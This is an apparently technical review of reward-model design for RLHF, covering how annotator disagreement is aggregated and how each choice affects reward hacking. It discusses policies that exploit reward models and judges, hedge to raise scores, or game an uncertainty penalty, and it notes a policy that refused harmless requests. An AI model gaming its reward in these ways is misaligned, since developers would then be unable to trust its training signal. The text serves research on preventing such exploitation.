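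"None as worse" also includes a large drop. With Skywork V2 and the stronger penalty, the average MATH score fell from 51.6% to 33.4% after clustering. The standard deviation was 28.3 points, so the drop was not significant by the researchers' test. The figures are consistent with two successful runs and one near zero. Viswanathan and colleagues report that one run failed by answering the examples in the prompt instead of the actual problem, and that policies trained on original scores sometimes failed the same way. Clustering may therefore not have caused the failure, but three runs are too few to show that it is harmless. With the weaker penalty, Skywork V2's average also fell slightly, from 50.1% to 47.8%.

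All the policies started from the same model, Llama 3.1 8B, and used the same training algorithm, GRPO, which reinforces answers that score above their group's average. The benchmarks also suit the theory, because a maths answer is usually right or wrong. They provide less evidence about tact or clarity, where answers could improve in many small steps.

### Pass or fail in practical systems

Some developers make the scale coarser before they train the policy. StepFun's *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model that searches for information and writes research reports. During reinforcement learning, a judge model checked each report against a list of requirements and marked each requirement as fully satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. StepFun initially gave these verdicts values of 1, 0.5 and 0.

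Strong language models agreed less with one another, and with human experts, about the middle category, which covered partial cases, so StepFun removed it. Partial success on a desirable feature, such as citing the relevant law, now counts as 0. Even a partial occurrence of an undesirable feature, such as an unsupported claim, counts as 1 and receives the full penalty. The policy can therefore no longer earn partial credit by doing many things badly.

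This rule removes some disagreements and enlarges others. If one judge calls a desirable feature partially satisfied and another calls it absent, their values change from 0.5 and 0 to 0 and 0. If the second judge instead calls it fully satisfied, the difference between their values grows from 0.5 to 1. The new values are less noisy only if judges mostly disagree about whether a desirable feature is absent or partially satisfied, or whether an undesirable one is partially or fully satisfied. StepFun reports that the reward rose throughout training, but it would also rise if the policy were learning to exploit the judge.

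In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ask human annotators to make pass-or-fail decisions from the start. Their reward model judges generated videos, and annotators check one video at a time for problems such as deformed bodies or impossible physics. Five annotators had a raw agreement of 77.3% when they judged videos this way and 54.7% when they compared videos in pairs. Fleiss's kappa, a chance-corrected measure like Cohen's, was 0.49 for single videos and 0.35 for pairs, so the improvement is smaller after correcting for chance.

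Lian and colleagues build comparisons from these decisions by pairing passes with failures, even if the videos came from different prompts. Ordinary log-loss on these pairs would widen the gap between passes and failures but would not directly limit the spread among passes. One passing video might score far above another because of an irrelevant feature, and a policy could learn to reproduce that feature. To prevent this, they also pair passing videos with each other and treat each pair as a tie, with a soft label of 0.5. This brought the scores of passing videos closer together. They do not treat pairs of failures as ties, because one failed video may be much worse than another.

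An averaging fit treats an even split between annotators the same way. Lian and colleagues commit to a class for each video but use a soft label to keep equally acceptable videos close.

### Objections to committing

The first problem with majority labels is that they put no upper limit on the reward model's score gaps. Smoothing every label equally caps the gaps, but it gives a six-to-four majority the same target as a unanimous verdict, so the targets still contain no information about which preferences people disagreed on.

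Committing to the most common rating can also favour polarising answers, such as the wine-stain answer that opens with a joke. Sorting answers into classes can be more cautious. For example, StepFun's rule for undesirable features penalises an answer even when the problem is only partial. That protection depends on where the developer sets the boundary, and the same problem could go unpenalised under a different one.

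Coarse classes also create a new incentive at their boundaries. If hedging adds a tiny amount to an answer's score, the reward stays the same when the answer remains in its class but rises by a full point when the answer moves into the next one. Clustering reduces the number of pairs in which a small flaw affects the reward, but increases the flaw's effect on some of the remaining pairs. The overall result was favourable in the hedging experiment, but other flaws may lie closer to a boundary.

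The remaining objection is that coarse rewards slow learning. If the policy has a 5% chance of writing a passing answer to a difficult prompt, a group of eight answers has a 66% chance of containing only failures. A pass-or-fail reward then gives all eight the same score, so the policy learns nothing from that group under GRPO. A finer score could reward the best failed attempt and help the policy improve.

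Viswanathan and colleagues accept that clustering may reduce a policy's peak ability for this reason. Some researchers want reward models with widely spread scores, and Viswanathan and colleagues reply that the spread should come from differences in quality. When equally good answers get different scores, the policy learns to favor some of them for reasons other than quality. Their method can create more than two clusters, so it can still reward partial progress when the score differences are large enough. But an explanation may become a little clearer several times before it reaches the next cluster, and none of those improvements would earn a higher reward on its own.

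## The case for keeping the whole spread of judgements

An averaging fit gives 2.65 to the wine stain answer that 55% of annotators rated 4 and 45% rated 1. It gives the same score to a dull answer that 65% rated 3 and 35% rated 2. A mode-seeking fit ranks the first answer higher, with a score of 4 against 3. Neither fit shows that nearly half the annotators thought the first answer was bad. A distributional reward model keeps that information. A developer can then train the policy to avoid answers that divide people, or answers that the reward model has too little training data to score reliably.

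Comparisons lose the same information. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that a Bradley-Terry model trained on vote shares can represent disagreement only by shrinking the score gap. A small gap can therefore mean that the two answers are almost alike or that people disagree strongly about both.

### How Bradley-Terry training counts votes

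Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or which instructions she followed. They prove that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks answers by Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that an annotator prefers it to another answer in the pool.

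The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair compared equally often. At the minimum of the log-loss, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite. Predicted wins rise with the score, so an answer that wins more often gets a higher score.

This ranking can differ from the ranking by average value. Suppose six people want a quick answer about the stain and four care mostly about the shirt, and they value three answers as follows:

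| Answer | Value to each of the six | Value to each of the four | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: short, no warning | 4 | 1 | 2.8 |
| B: longer, with the warning | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| C: rambling, with the warning | 2 | 3 | 2.4 |

If the data contains only A and B, A wins six votes to four and its fitted score is 0.41 higher, although B is worth a full point more on average. Adding C puts B ahead of A by about 0.3 in the best-fitting scores, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A beats each of the other answers with probability 0.6, so its Borda count (its average probability of winning) is 0.6. B beats A with probability 0.4 but always beats C, so its Borda count is 0.7. The reward model then predicts that 42% of people prefer A to B, when the true share is 60%, because one score per answer can't reproduce the votes of two groups with different priorities.

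B has the higher average value here, but that can't be determined from the votes. Suppose the six had valued the answers at 5, 2 and 1 and the four at 3, 5 and 4. Everyone would rank the answers as before, so the reward model would be the same, but A would now have the higher average, 4.2 to 3.2. An averaging fit to comparisons averages votes rather than how much people value the answers, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone.

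The two rankings agree when each annotator's deviations from the average are random and follow the same distribution for every answer. Momentary lapses of judgement might roughly fit that description, but disagreements between groups with different priorities don't.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises school students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes would remove advice that is a slight nuisance to most users and very valuable to a few. But the researchers also warn that following whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

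A Borda count also gives annotators a reason to lie. In the example with three answers, the six people who want A could claim to prefer the rambling answer C to B. That would lower B's count to 0.4 and put A first.

### Scoring an answer by its worst reception

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a reward model to predict a distribution of values for each answer. One version predicts the mean and variance of a normal distribution. The other assigns probabilities to a fixed set of values, so it can represent two peaks. Both learn from comparisons, much like the model that scored answers from 1 to 9.

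The developer can then use a low quantile of the distribution as the reward. The researchers use the 0.01 quantile, the value that a draw falls below only 1% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations. The answer rated 4 by 55% of annotators and 1 by the rest would get a reward of 1, while an answer that everyone rated 3 would still get 3.

They tested this on Anthropic's comparisons, in which annotators judged half the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward models had no information about which standard applied. The test measured how often a reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a prompt designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply.

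| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bradley-Terry | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed set of values | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed set of values, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Before Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the quantile, the distributional models did worse than the ordinary one. The benefit came from using the spread, which is wide for a harmful but informative reply because one set of annotators rates it highly and the other rates it poorly. The researchers measured only how reward models rank existing replies and did not train a policy against the quantile.

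### Why comparisons don't fix the spread

A Gaussian reward model gives each answer a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. The predicted chance that the first answer wins is

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fang and colleagues note that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by 10 leaves this probability unchanged, as does adding a constant to every mean. Comparisons therefore can't determine the actual size of either quantity.

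That ambiguity is fairly harmless by itself. Multiplying everything by 10 also multiplies every quantile by 10, so the ranking stays the same, and changing beta can undo the remaining effect. The larger problem is having only two answers for most prompts. A vote on them gives one number, but the model has to estimate two means and two standard deviations. A 60% vote fits a mean gap of 0.36 if both standard deviations are 1, and a mean gap of 1.07 if both are 3. The vote also can't show which answer people disagree about. Fang and colleagues found that the means and standard deviations in their Gaussian model were strongly correlated, so the standard deviations added little information.

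They repair this with two coarse labels on each answer, which they call anchors. The labels record whether the answer's quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and whether it exceeds a high threshold $\tau_2$, much like sorting answers into bad, normal and good. If $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the probabilities of exceeding the thresholds and $z_k=\Phi^{-1}(q_k)$, then

$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1.$$

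The probabilities that an answer exceeds two known thresholds are enough to find its mean and standard deviation. With thresholds of 2 and 4, probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31 give a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, while probabilities of 0.977 and 0.023 give the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.5.

The anchor labels came from an existing reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. After training on MultiPref, the anchored models scored between 78.4% and 82.1% on RewardBench, compared with 73.2% for the plain Gaussian model. The anchored models had extra supervision from strong models, so some of this gain may be unrelated to variance. Each label also came from a single score for the answer, so the fitted spread may reflect both how hard the judge's score is to predict and how much people disagree.

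Fang and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter policy with reinforcement learning and measured true quality with a separate 13-billion-parameter reward model. The policy improved steadily throughout training with the anchored models. The plain Gaussian model quickly led to reward hacking, so predicting a spread was not enough to prevent it. One possible reason is that a Gaussian model can fit a split vote by widening the spread while leaving a large gap between the means. A policy trained on the means would then lose the benefit of averaging, which is that it keeps such gaps small.

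In the same experiment, Fang and colleagues compared averaging with mode-seeking by training one Bradley-Terry model on the share of MultiPref annotators who preferred each answer and another on the majority verdict. The majority-label model had larger score gaps and higher RewardBench accuracy (75.9% against 71.7%). The two models gave similar results when used to pick the best of several answers. But the researchers report that the majority-label model degraded quickly under reinforcement learning because of hacking, and they don't report this for the vote-share model.

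This result is what we would expect from the argument for averaging, and it shows that a more accurate reward model can be easier to exploit. However, it comes from one dataset and a very small policy, and the votes recorded only which answer won, not by how much. The scale of the rewards may also explain part of the result. If both runs used the same beta, the majority-label model's larger reward gaps made its KL penalty weaker relative to the reward, and a fair test would have to adjust beta for each model.

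### Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty

The simplest way to use a spread is to subtract a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean:

$$r^*=r-\lambda s.$$

Suppose a witty answer about the wine stain gets ratings of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and a plain one gets 4, 4, 4, 4 and 3. The means are 4.2 and 3.8, and the standard deviations are 1.6 and 0.4. Without a penalty, the witty answer leads by 0.4. If $\lambda$ times the standard deviation is subtracted from each mean, the plain answer leads by 3.64 to 3.56 when $\lambda$ is 0.4, and by 0.8 when $\lambda$ is 1. If the policy starts out equally likely to write either answer and beta is 0.1, the best policy writes the witty answer about 55 times as often as the plain one when there is no penalty, and the plain answer about 3,000 times as often as the witty one when $\lambda$ is 1. The order changes at $\lambda=1/3$, and nothing in the ratings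 shows whether that value is right or wrong.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a different penalty. Their model also predicts a normal distribution for each answer, but they argue that a given standard deviation means little until one knows how far apart the answers' means are. They therefore measure how much an answer's distribution overlaps with those of other answers. For two answers the overlap is

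$$\mathrm{BC}=\sqrt{\frac{2s_1s_2}{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{(r_1-r_2)^2}{4(s_1^2+s_2^2)}\right),$$

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions far apart. An answer's uncertainty $u$ is its average overlap with answers that the policy wrote earlier in training, and the reward is $r-\lambda u$.

They trained a 3-billion-parameter policy on Anthropic's prompts and had GPT-4o mini compare its answers with GPT-4o's. With an ordinary reward model, the policy's win rate peaked at 49.1% after 640 steps and then fell. With the penalty, it peaked at 54.7% after 960 steps. A penalty based on the standard deviation did less well. The successful setting of $\lambda$ was 10. At zero, the policy did about as well as with the ordinary reward model, which again suggests that a spread helps only if the reward uses it. At 50, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy.

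The overlap penalty can widen the lead of an answer with an unusually high score. Suppose every earlier answer has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new answer with the same distribution overlaps completely and loses 10 points. An answer with a mean of 6 barely overlaps with the others and loses about 0.1, so its lead grows from 6 points to nearly 16. Hacking tends to produce absurdly high scores like this, and the formula treats them as certain. In a real run the effect would be weaker, because earlier answers vary and the policy's newest answers keep joining the comparison group. The penalty improved the policy in this experiment, but the formula is not guaranteed to penalize outliers.

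### Distributions with more than one peak

A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent ratings that cluster at both 4 and 1. *Diffusion Reward Models*, which Wang, He and colleagues (2026) released in September, removes this restriction. Their reward model uses the same technique as image generators. It starts with random noise and refines it into a score in ten steps, guided by a language model's internal representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, which can gather around several peaks.

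HelpSteer2 includes several human ratings of the same answer, so Wang and colleagues could compare the predicted spread of ratings with the real one. On 43% of answers, the helpfulness ratings differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. The comparison used the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For helpfulness, the model's predictions were 0.80 from the human ratings, compared with 1.03 for a baseline that always predicted the dataset's overall distribution. The model also had the lower distance for correctness, but the baseline did slightly better there on two other measures.

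The model predicted several peaks for 63.2% of the answers that received both high and low helpfulness ratings, and for 37.6% of the answers whose ratings differed by at most one point. Several peaks are therefore some evidence of disagreement, but a policy trained to avoid them would often avoid answers that people agree about.

In policy training, the diffusion model raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's score on MT-Bench to 74.8, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for two ordinary reward models. On Arena-Hard v2, the scores were 2.0, 1.3 and 1.0 respectively. The reward was the mean of the sampled scores, with no penalty for uncertainty, so these gains may reflect a more accurate mean. The researchers tested a penalty only when choosing among existing answers. Subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the score improved the choice by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points, a small benefit from modelling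 the whole distribution.

### One reward function for each point of view

A developer can also keep the disagreement by training several reward functions. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues give each function a weight and require pairwise calibration, which means that for every pair of answers, the total weight of the functions that prefer the first answer equals the share of annotators who prefer it. For the six-to-four vote, one function with weight 0.6 could prefer A and another with weight 0.4 could prefer B. A single reward function has to put one answer first, which amounts to predicting a unanimous vote, so its squared error on this pair is at least 0.16.

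The developer then trains a separate policy on each reward function. They can show users answers from several policies, merge those answers into one, choose the policy that suits a particular user, or pick a policy at random according to the weights. Picking at random would produce the short answer about 60% of the time, whereas a policy trained on a single averaging reward model with a beta of 0.1 would produce it about 58 times as often as the long one.

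Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated set of functions is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt with exact vote shares. But a small set can come close, because the number of functions needed grows only in proportion to one over the error the developer accepts. They also show that a developer can remove functions that disagree with the population unusually often without losing much calibration.

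The reward functions don't reveal which preferences the same annotators hold. Suppose half the annotators prefer short answers and half prefer jokes. The people who like short answers may all like jokes or may all dislike them, and separate votes on the two questions come out at 50% either way. Calibration also doesn't stop reward hacking. Each policy still maximises a single learned score, so if the minority's reward function overrates hedging, the policy trained on it will hedge.

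### Divided people and an ignorant model

A wide spread can mean that people disagree or that the reward model has seen too little data. More data reduces only the second kind of uncertainty. Asking a thousand more people about the short and long answers would give a better estimate of the 60% vote, but people would still disagree. In Zhu and colleagues' example of an answer with a single verdict, a hundred more verdicts would remove most of the doubt.

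Siththaranjan and colleagues aim to measure only disagreement, and say that their distributions may not narrow to a point even with unlimited data. Sun and colleagues produce a single uncertainty value that responds to both disagreement and a lack of data. When they reversed a growing share of the training labels, this value rose until half the labels were reversed and then fell, as expected if it tracks conflict between labels. It was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat. A developer who sees a high value therefore can't tell whether to collect more data or accept that people differ.

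Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, measures the model's ignorance by the disagreement among several value estimates, and human disagreement by the variation among simulated annotators. The method reduces the reward for both. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of hacking, but in grid worlds and simulated robots, which differ greatly from language models. The method also assumes that errors in the reward grow with uncertainty, so, like Zhu and colleagues' smoothing, it misses a bias that most annotators share.

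| Method | Disagreement among people | The model's own uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Siththaranjan and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Fang and colleagues | Yes, mixed with the difficulty of predicting anchor labels | Not separately |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Yes, in the same number |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, by fitting the distribution of ratings | Not separately |
| Halpern and colleagues | Yes, as vote shares | No |
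| Singha | Yes | Yes, as a separate number |

(Ensembles of ordinary reward models measure mainly the model's own uncertainty.)

As with the seven-to-three vote, a split can come from people with firm but opposed views or from people who are each torn. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What a Calibrated Probability Hides*, argue that the two cases need different remedies. In their example, viewers of a Van Gogh night scene choose "contentment" and "sadness" equally often. If the viewers are divided, it helps to find out who is looking. If each is torn, they need more information. The information lost by ignoring the groups, measured as mutual information, is $\ln 2$ (about 0.69) when the viewers are divided and zero when they are all torn.

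Li and colleagues train models to predict how people will answer a question. The model lists beliefs, estimates how common each one is, and predicts how people who hold it would answer. For each recorded answer, Bayes' rule then gives more weight to the beliefs that made that answer likely. On a set of opinion surveys, the gap between predicted and actual answers within groups was 44% smaller than with the best alternative.

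Their baselines also show that a mode-seeking reward, which favours the most common answer, can make a model's predictions match the population less closely. On the same surveys, one 4-billion-parameter model started with a divergence of 0.060 from the population's answers, where zero means a perfect match. Training with the log score, which favours the full distribution of answers, reduced this to 0.036. Training with a mode-seeking reward for naming the exact answer that a person gave raised it to 0.182. These models predict people's choices and don't serve as rewards for another policy, so the experiment shows how much information is lost by favouring the most common answer, but not whether a policy would exploit the missing information.

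### Objections to using the spread

Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so a developer who has predicted a whole distribution must still reduce it to one by choosing a quantile or a value of $\lambda$. This choice determines how much power a minority of annotators has. At the 0.01 quantile, two unhappy annotators in a hundred can determine an answer's score, whereas with $\lambda$ at zero they count no more than anyone else. Because she has the distribution, she can at least change this setting without collecting new judgements.

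A penalty can also favour bland answers. Suppose five annotators all rate one answer 4, and rate another 4, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The second answer has a mean of 4.2 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With $\lambda$ at 1 it scores 3.8, below the first answer, although nobody rated it lower and one person rated it higher. A low quantile of the actual ratings avoids this mistake because a few unusually high ratings don't affect it, but this also means it doesn't reward the policy for answers that get them.

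A penalty for disagreement is most likely to produce bland answers when annotators agree about one answer but not the others. If every answer to a political question divides annotators equally, the penalty lowers all the scores by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. If everyone gives an evasive answer a 3, the penalty favours it over a frank answer that some people love and others hate. The limited evidence is somewhat reassuring. Sun and colleagues give examples in which the policy trained on the ordinary reward model refused harmless requests, while the policy trained with the uncertainty penalty answered them normally.

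A network predicts the spread, and a policy can learn to exploit its predictions. With Sun and colleagues' penalty weight of 10, lowering the estimated uncertainty by 0.1 increases the reward as much as raising the mean score by one point. The policy might lower the estimate by writing clearer answers, or by finding phrases that the reward model treats as uncontroversial. Human ratings can check the estimate on training answers, as Wang and colleagues did, but the policy's later answers may differ from those. A developer would need to have several people rate a sample of the new answers, then compare their disagreement with the predicted spread. If the predicted spread kept falling while the ratings stayed as divided as before, the policy would be hacking the penalty.

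## Whether disagreement is error or a real difference in preference

Suppose six of ten annotators prefer a short answer about a wine stain, and four prefer a long one. If the short answer is better and the four made mistakes, a majority vote gives the right label. If the four want something different from the six, a majority vote discards their preference, and an average gives a score that fits neither group. The votes are the same in both cases, so a trainer needs other evidence about why the annotators disagree.

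### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* uses the individual verdicts from two datasets whose makers had previously published only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of answers, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000. The paper counts a pair as contested if annotators preferred different answers, unless all of them chose a tie or only a slight preference. Contested pairs made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2.

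They read 100 contested pairs from each dataset to build a list of causes. Three of them then labelled 50 more from each to check that they could apply the list consistently, and reached a kappa of just under 0.6. A pair could have several causes, of which these were the main ones outside refusals:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
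| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement is not annotator error, because factors such as length, complexity and unclear prompts influence more than 75% of disagreements.

However, the taxonomy describes how the answers differ, and nobody asked the annotators why they chose as they did. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the answers are 356 and 53 words long. Length is the obvious reason for annotators to disagree, but an annotator could also have skimmed the long answer, or might choose differently next week. The taxonomy shows that annotators had something to disagree about, but not that each of them had a stable preference.

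### How reward models treat contested pairs

The researchers trained one Bradley-Terry reward model on the majority verdict for each pair and another on every annotator's verdict. They then measured the probability that each model gave to whichever answer it preferred, using 500 new pairs from MultiPref:

| Type of pair | Majority labels | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree on a winner | 0.79 | 0.67 |
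| Most annotators call it a tie | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Contested | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 0.82 | 0.69 |

The majority-label model was as confident about contested pairs as about agreed ones, as critics of majority labels would expect. Training on all verdicts lowered confidence, but by about as much on agreed pairs as on contested ones, which is more awkward for defenders of averaging. It roughly halved the score gaps everywhere, since a probability of 0.80 corresponds to a gap of about 1.4 and 0.66 to about 0.7. A developer could get much the same protection by doubling beta.

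Averaging keeps the gap small on a new contested pair only if the network can predict that people would disagree about it, which these networks apparently could not do.

A distributional reward model did somewhat better. Like one of Siththaranjan and colleagues' models, it predicts a mean and a variance for each answer, but it also learns from ties and grades of preference. A score difference of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, one between 0.5 and 1.5 means "slightly better", and anything larger means "significantly better".

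On MultiPref its accuracy was 66.4%, almost the same as the majority-label model's 66.3%, but it was better at spotting contested pairs. Given one strongly contested pair and one other pair, it gave the contested one the higher disagreement score 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the majority-label model, which is slightly worse than chance. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 64.8%. The researchers suggest removing the flagged pairs or handling them separately during policy training, but they did not train a policy. At these rates, a developer would also flag many pairs on which people agree.

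### Evidence of mistaken labels

*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a popular open reward model trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. On 26% of the pairs, the model still gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. On 8% of the pairs, an earlier version of the model had given the human's choice the higher score before training on this data.

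The researchers also had GPT-4 Turbo label each answer as helpful or harmless. Its labels matched the human's on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of those it had ranked wrongly both times. The two separately trained models tended to disagree with the same human labels, which suggests that some of those labels were mistakes, though both models may have learned the same bias. Because each of these comparisons has only one human label, the data can't distinguish an annotator's unusual taste from a mistake.

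GPT-4 Turbo gave both answers the same labels on 73% of all pairs, so the agreement rates can cover only the other 27%. Revel and colleagues checked some pairs by hand and often could not tell the answers apart either. They leave open whether the human verdicts on such pairs are noisy or the reward model is too inaccurate. If the answers really are equally good, a vote between them reflects neither error nor a real minority preference, and the best score gap is zero, but a majority label would still mark one answer as better.

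*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes disagreement in preference data as label noise and reports noise estimates of up to nearly 50% in public datasets. It also reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. This pattern would be expected whether disagreement came from error or from real differences in preference, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

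*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found evidence for both views. Its trained annotators repeatedly encountered pairs that were ambiguous or depended on context, yet reward models improved substantially when trained on verified labels with clear guidelines. Guidelines can make labels more consistent by correcting careless judgments, but also by imposing one answer to a question of taste, such as instructing every annotator to prefer brevity.

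### Annotators who contradict themselves

The dispute so far assumes that each annotator has a preference, even if she sometimes reports it wrongly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) questions that assumption. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion about and make up preferences on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

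The researchers searched PRISM, a dataset of ratings from 1 to 100, for cases where the same person had rated nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 cases, or 20%. The exchanges were exactly the same in 44 of those cases, which the researchers sorted by likely cause. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning there was nothing to have a preference about. For example, one annotator had rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They classed another 14 as preferences constructed on the spot, such as ratings of 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like careless reading, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

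These proportions describe only ratings the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they do not show that 57% of all ratings are empty. The sorting also relies on the researchers' judgement of what a person could reasonably have a view about.

Annotators in PluriHarms rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, the same person's two ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

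These inconsistencies do not cancel out. The less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This favours screening the verdicts before choosing how to fit the reward model.

But part of the link between strictness and consistency may come from the scale. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look both strict and consistent, because her ratings have little room to vary. Screening might then remove people with a lenient outlook as well as people with none. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody yet knows whether such filtering improves reward models.

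### Two ways to act on disagreement

A trainer who believes that disagreement is informative can tell the reward model about it. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, do this with the margin from *Llama 2*, but base its size on how many people agree instead of on how strongly one person feels. If $k$ of $n$ votes go to the first answer, the margin is

$$m=\frac{|k-n/2|}{n/2}.$$

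Collecting several human votes per pair would have cost too much, so the researchers sampled Llama 3 70B's answer ten times per pair and counted each answer as a vote. A unanimous vote gives a margin of 1, a seven-to-three vote gives 0.4, and an even split gives 0.

In a test, three people guessed how ten others would split on each of 150 pairs. This resembles Liu, Pan and colleagues' suggestion that annotators should estimate the population's view, and Padmakumar and colleagues say asking for these guesses was more reliable than asking the three for their own preferences. The margin raised the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the guesses from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 pairs with several acceptable answers, but the correlation stayed at 0.80 on the 44 pairs with a single correct answer.

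The method widens the reward gap where the synthetic votes agree but doesn't cap it where they split, because a margin of zero leaves the ordinary log-loss on one hard label. The formula also ignores which side the votes favour. If all ten contradict the human label, the margin is still 1, and training pushes hardest towards a label that every synthetic voter rejected. Ten samples from one language model may also reflect that model's uncertainty rather than how ten people would disagree. The researchers measured only predictions, so the effect on reward hacking is unknown.

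Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues against pooling different people's preferences. If 60% of people like direct answers and 40% like caveats, a pooled reward favours directness for everyone, and someone with minority tastes in length, formality and detail gets an answer that suits her on none of them. Gârbacea proposes letting models adapt their style and technical level to each user, while keeping factual accuracy and safety the same for all.

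The paper also argues, without testing it, that pooled rewards are especially easy to hack, because averaging inconsistent verdicts creates false patterns that a policy can exploit. Fang and colleagues reported rapid hacking with majority labels but not with averaged votes. Personal reward models could even make hacking easier, since each would learn from fewer verdicts, and Zhu and colleagues traced hacking to sparse data.

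Gârbacea responds to the objection that preferences are too unstable to learn by arguing that some, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that a good model would treat these differently from passing moods. This is plausible, but a developer would first have to find out which preferences are stable.

### Asking the same annotator again

Repeating a question separates people who are torn from people who firmly disagree. Let $p$ be the probability that a particular annotator picks answer A each time she sees a pair, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p$ across annotators. If repeated verdicts are independent, the same person agrees with herself with probability $\mathbb{E}[p^2+(1-p)^2]$, and two different people agree with probability $\bar p^2+(1-\bar p)^2$. Subtracting gives

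$$\text{agreement with oneself}-\text{agreement with others}=2\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

When a vote splits seven to three for A over B, two different people agree 58% of the time. If everyone is torn and picks A with probability 0.7, the same person asked twice also gives the same answer 58% of the time. If seven people firmly prefer A and three firmly prefer B, each person gives the same answer every time.

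A difference near zero means there are no stable groups with different preferences for a distributional or personalised reward model to represent. The level of agreement then helps to choose between the remaining fits. If people repeat their verdicts 95% of the time, the exceptions are probably slips, and it is safe to fit the majority verdict. If they repeat them little more than half the time, they barely have a preference, and the small reward gap from an averaging fit is more accurate than treating the majority verdict as a clear win.

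*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of how consistently people repeat their own judgments. Ten people judged pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". If a soft label should predict the same person's next verdict, these rates suggest targets of about 0.74 and 0.59, well below the usual 0.95 and 0.75. However, ten people are too few to set labels from, and the test counted a switch to a tie as a change. It also can't compare this consistency with agreement between people, because each participant judged answers to their own queries.

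Judgements of similarity can be much steadier. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how alike two answers were on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating fell within one point of the original. Yet the rank correlation between different annotators was only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. The two measures aren't directly comparable, but this is roughly the pattern we would expect if each annotator had a stable personal standard.

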